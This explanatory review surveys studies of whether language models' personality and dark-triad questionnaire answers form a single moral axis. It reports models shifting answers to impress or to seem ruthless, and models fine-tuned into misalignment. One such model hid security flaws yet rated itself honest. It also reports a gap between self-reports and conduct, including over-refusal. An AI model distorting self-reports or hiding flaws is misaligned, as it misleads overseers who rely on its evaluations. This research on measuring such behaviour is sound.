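The Big Five traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). The dark triad is Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation for personal gain), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness with little empathy).

In people, the socially desirable ends of the Big Five traits tend to correlate, and the dark triad traits share a "dark core", a readiness to benefit oneself at others' expense. A general factor in the Big Five would run from anxious and disorganized to calm and sociable, which has little to do with morality, while a general factor in the dark triad would be much closer to the bad end of a moral axis.

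### Whether models reproduce the human structure

An early test found no such structure in models. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, used one questionnaire on the six HEXACO traits and another on dark traits. They gave both to 365 people and ran them about 400 times on each of three GPT models. The people's answers roughly formed the expected groups, but the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 formed mostly arbitrary groups, and the models' answers to the dark items had too little in common for a factor analysis. In GPT-3.5, honesty-humility correlated positively with every dark trait, at about 0.41, whereas in people the correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57.

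Failing to find the human trait structure in one model's repeated answers is weak evidence against an axis, because those answers vary mainly through random sampling. Four hundred questionnaires completed by the same person might not show that structure either.

Comparing many models avoids this problem but reveals another. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models. About half the items are reversed, so agreeing with them means less of the trait. An anxious person might answer 4 out of 5 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". If a model answers 4 to both, its answers don't measure anxiety and show only that it tends to choose high numbers.

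If ρ is the correlation, across respondents, between average answers to normal and to reversed items, and both averages vary equally, then

share of variation due to this habit = (1 + ρ) / 2

In about 21,000 people, ρ ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, so the habit accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation. In the models, ρ ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, and the habit accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the 46 open-source ones, but they still did not answer as people do.

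This response bias can create a false dark core. On a questionnaire with few reversed items, models that tend to agree will score high on all three dark traits, and models that tend to disagree will score low.

The largest recent factor analysis found a dominant component. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and reduced each questionnaire to one score. The first principal component explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores, and the second explained 12.0%. These figures overstate how one-dimensional the answers are, because keeping one score per questionnaire discards any other dimensions within it.

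The component also does not look like good versus bad. Models at one end more readily claimed bodily sensations and an inner life. They also agreed more with statements that human raters considered socially undesirable, but the statements most closely associated with that end included ones about friendship at work as well as emotional overwhelm. Statements about loneliness and impulsiveness were associated with the other end. Six properties of the statements, including inner-life content and social desirability, together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how the statements related to the component.

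Models can reproduce something closer to the human structure when they play many different people. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) recovered the Big Five fairly well on new items, with an average agreement of 0.85 (1 is perfect), but it had built the human correlations between traits into its simulated respondents. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), "deceptive", "manipulative" and "sly" formed a dishonesty factor, separate from introversion and assertiveness. These results show what models have learned about human character, but their own dispositions may be organized differently.

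### Giving the approved answer

Socially desirable responding, or choosing the answer that makes a good impression, is the main rival explanation for a good-versus-bad factor. Let a be how strongly a model prefers approved answers, and let w be positive for approved traits and negative for disapproved ones. Then

score on a trait = w × a + a part specific to that trait

If differences in a account for 60% of the variance in each of the eight traits above, every pair of traits correlates at +0.6 or −0.6. The first component then explains (1 + 7 × 0.6)/8 = 65% of the variance, with agreeableness and conscientiousness at one end and neuroticism and the dark triad at the other. Differences in how strongly the models favor answers that make them look good would then appear to be differences in goodness.

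Reversed items do not detect a model's bias toward answers that look calm. A model with this bias agrees that it keeps its cool and denies that it worries, as a calm person would. Meyer and colleagues' method would count these answers as evidence of a real trait.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to remove the incentive to give socially desirable answers by pairing about equally desirable statements about different traits. A model might have to say whether "Respect others" or "Remain calm under pressure" describes it better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and the two statements in a pair differed by at most 0.18 points. The two models' ratings of single trait words, made in the same way, correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

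Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. They answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression, either rating 60 statements individually or comparing the same statements in 30 matched pairs. The instruction to impress significantly shifted all five traits in all nine models when they rated statements individually, but only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant when they compared pairs. The average shift typically fell from more than half a standard deviation to less than half.

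The pairs produced half as many answers, which makes statistical significance harder to reach, and they recovered the invented profiles somewhat less accurately. Okada and colleagues also measured how much models can distort their answers when asked to, not how much they do by default.

A more basic limitation of matched pairs, when testing for a single axis, is that they can't distinguish real general goodness from a bias toward favorable self-description. A model that really was better than another in every respect would deserve a higher rating on both statements in a pair, so comparing the statements would cancel its advantage along with the bias. The method is still good at revealing differences between specific traits.

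*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for the dark triad traits. The models chose what to do in about 1,000 everyday situations per trait, and the score was the share of choices that fit the trait. Under neutral instructions, Machiavellianism was typically highest and psychopathy close to zero, so the models did not score at the same level on all three traits.

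In the main experiment, the models got only hints about which answers would help them get a job. Most scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when they were supposedly applying to work at a psychological treatment center, and most scored higher on both when the job was to lead a harsh corporate restructuring. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, partly because scores near zero can hardly fall.

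In a second experiment, Popa and colleagues explicitly told the models to present themselves badly. When the models were told to seem ruthless for the restructuring job, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most of them, and psychopathy scores rose sharply in several. Telling the models to fake severe psychological impairment in a court case raised scores less, but still substantially, even though impairment is quite different from manipulativeness. Instructions to make a bad impression can therefore raise dark trait scores together without any change in a model's weights.

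### Training on a single dark trait

Fine-tuning offers a better test of whether the dark traits are connected. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to give the highest-scoring answers to questionnaires on one dark trait. The smallest training set, for Machiavellianism, had 36 items. Half of these answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the training did not simply teach agreement. The researchers then measured all three traits with a questionnaire that shared no items with the training set. The table gives the average rise on that questionnaire's five-point scale.

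| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| All three | +1.26 | +1.11 | +1.41 |

Training on any one trait raised all the traits, and training on the opposite answers lowered them all. Training on psychopathy raised each trait by about 83% as much as training on Machiavellianism did. We would expect this constant ratio if both datasets pushed the models along one axis by different amounts. Training on narcissism doesn't fit this pattern, because it raised narcissism more than the other two datasets did and raised the other traits less. Narcissism was also the trait least closely related to the other two in Lulla and colleagues' sample of 318 people. The results varied widely between models, so the constant ratio may be partly luck.

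The models' answers look more like those of a manipulative character who understands people well than the result of a general preference for bad answers. Scores for cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel, rose from 3.62 to 4.16 after training on narcissism and hardly changed after training on Machiavellianism, while emotional empathy fell. If the models had learned only to pick the disapproved answer, their cognitive empathy scores should have fallen too.

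The effects also spread unevenly to choices in hypothetical situations. Before training, the models endorsed 22.3% of harmful acts in dilemmas where the harm had no good moral justification. This rose to 54.0% after training on Machiavellianism and 40.3% after training on narcissism. The order was reversed for selfish lies, which rose from 1.03 out of a possible three to 1.43 after training on Machiavellianism and 1.62 after training on narcissism. The difference in lying is small, but placing each model at one point on a single axis can't explain both orders.

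### How misaligned models describe themselves

Emergently misaligned models were never trained on questionnaires, so their self-descriptions are more informative. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage the models rated themselves on six scales, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest.

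The average self-rating across the six scales, which run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after realignment. All six moved in the same direction, as expected if there is a single axis. But which scales were most affected depended on the training data. In the largest model, good versus evil was the least affected scale after training on wrong trivia, at 0.56, and the most affected after training on insecure code, at 0.66. The code-trained model gave itself its best rating, 0.33, on honesty, although it had learned to hide security flaws from users.

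Across 15 model versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated at 0.79 with an LLM judge's ratings of how harmful their answers to provocative prompts were. Much of this correlation comes from the large differences between the original, misaligned and realigned versions. The averages below show where the two measures differ.

| Version | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
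|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After wrong, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The trivia models' self-ratings recovered much more than their behavior did, mainly in the two smaller sizes. The harmfulness figures use only the answer the judge scored as most harmful out of ten for each prompt, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, a developer who relied on self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

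Moral questionnaires give a stranger result. Most of the models that Costa and Vicente trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly, unlike models playing toxic characters. These models also rated loyalty, authority and purity highly. In the abstract of an earlier version, Costa and Vicente describe the answers as converging toward "saturation near the scale ceiling". Vaugrante and colleagues also found that training GPT-4.1 on insecure code pushed its answers to a moral questionnaire further in the direction the original model favored, while training it on wrong trivia reversed them.

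Taken literally, high ratings on everything would mean that training on insecure code made the models more moral, which contradicts how they behave. More likely, the models tend to choose high numbers. Costa and Vicente attribute this tendency to a damaged ability to maintain a coherent character. In their role-play tests, GPT-4o answered the same question in the same role several times. Its answers differed by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5 in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, compared with two after training on secure code and none before training.

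The model could still follow instructions, since it answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple test that required the same kind of reply. Its answers also became more extreme on a Big Five questionnaire, where the share at either end of the scale rose from 29.8% to 60.4% after training on insecure code but fell slightly after training on secure code. More extreme answers can make traits look more strongly connected or opposed even when the underlying relationship between them hasn't changed.

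### Whether self-reports track conduct

Questionnaires written for people might fail on models because they ask about parties and moods. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about habits of AI assistants, such as flattery, excessive refusals and unnecessary disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five stable factors. The broadest resembled being a good assistant in general, but guardedness, which means refusing ambiguous requests, was almost unrelated to the other four.

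Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and these ratings was 0.09, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, even though people and LLM judges largely agreed about which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The clearest exception was wordiness, at 0.40, but with so few models even that could be chance.

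Relying only on LLM judges could have hidden this failure. On the good-assistant factor, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. This makes the 0.79 that Vaugrante and colleagues found less reliable, since their judge was also an LLM, GPT-4.1.

The findings of the two studies can both be correct. Harmful fine-tuning changes a model far more than ordinary assistants differ from each other, so its effect on self-reports can show up even when answering habits hide the smaller differences between assistants. Questionnaires therefore provide better evidence about a single axis when they compare one model before and after training than when they compare models from different developers. Even then, higher scores on every bad trait may show only that the model has learned to describe itself as a bad character.
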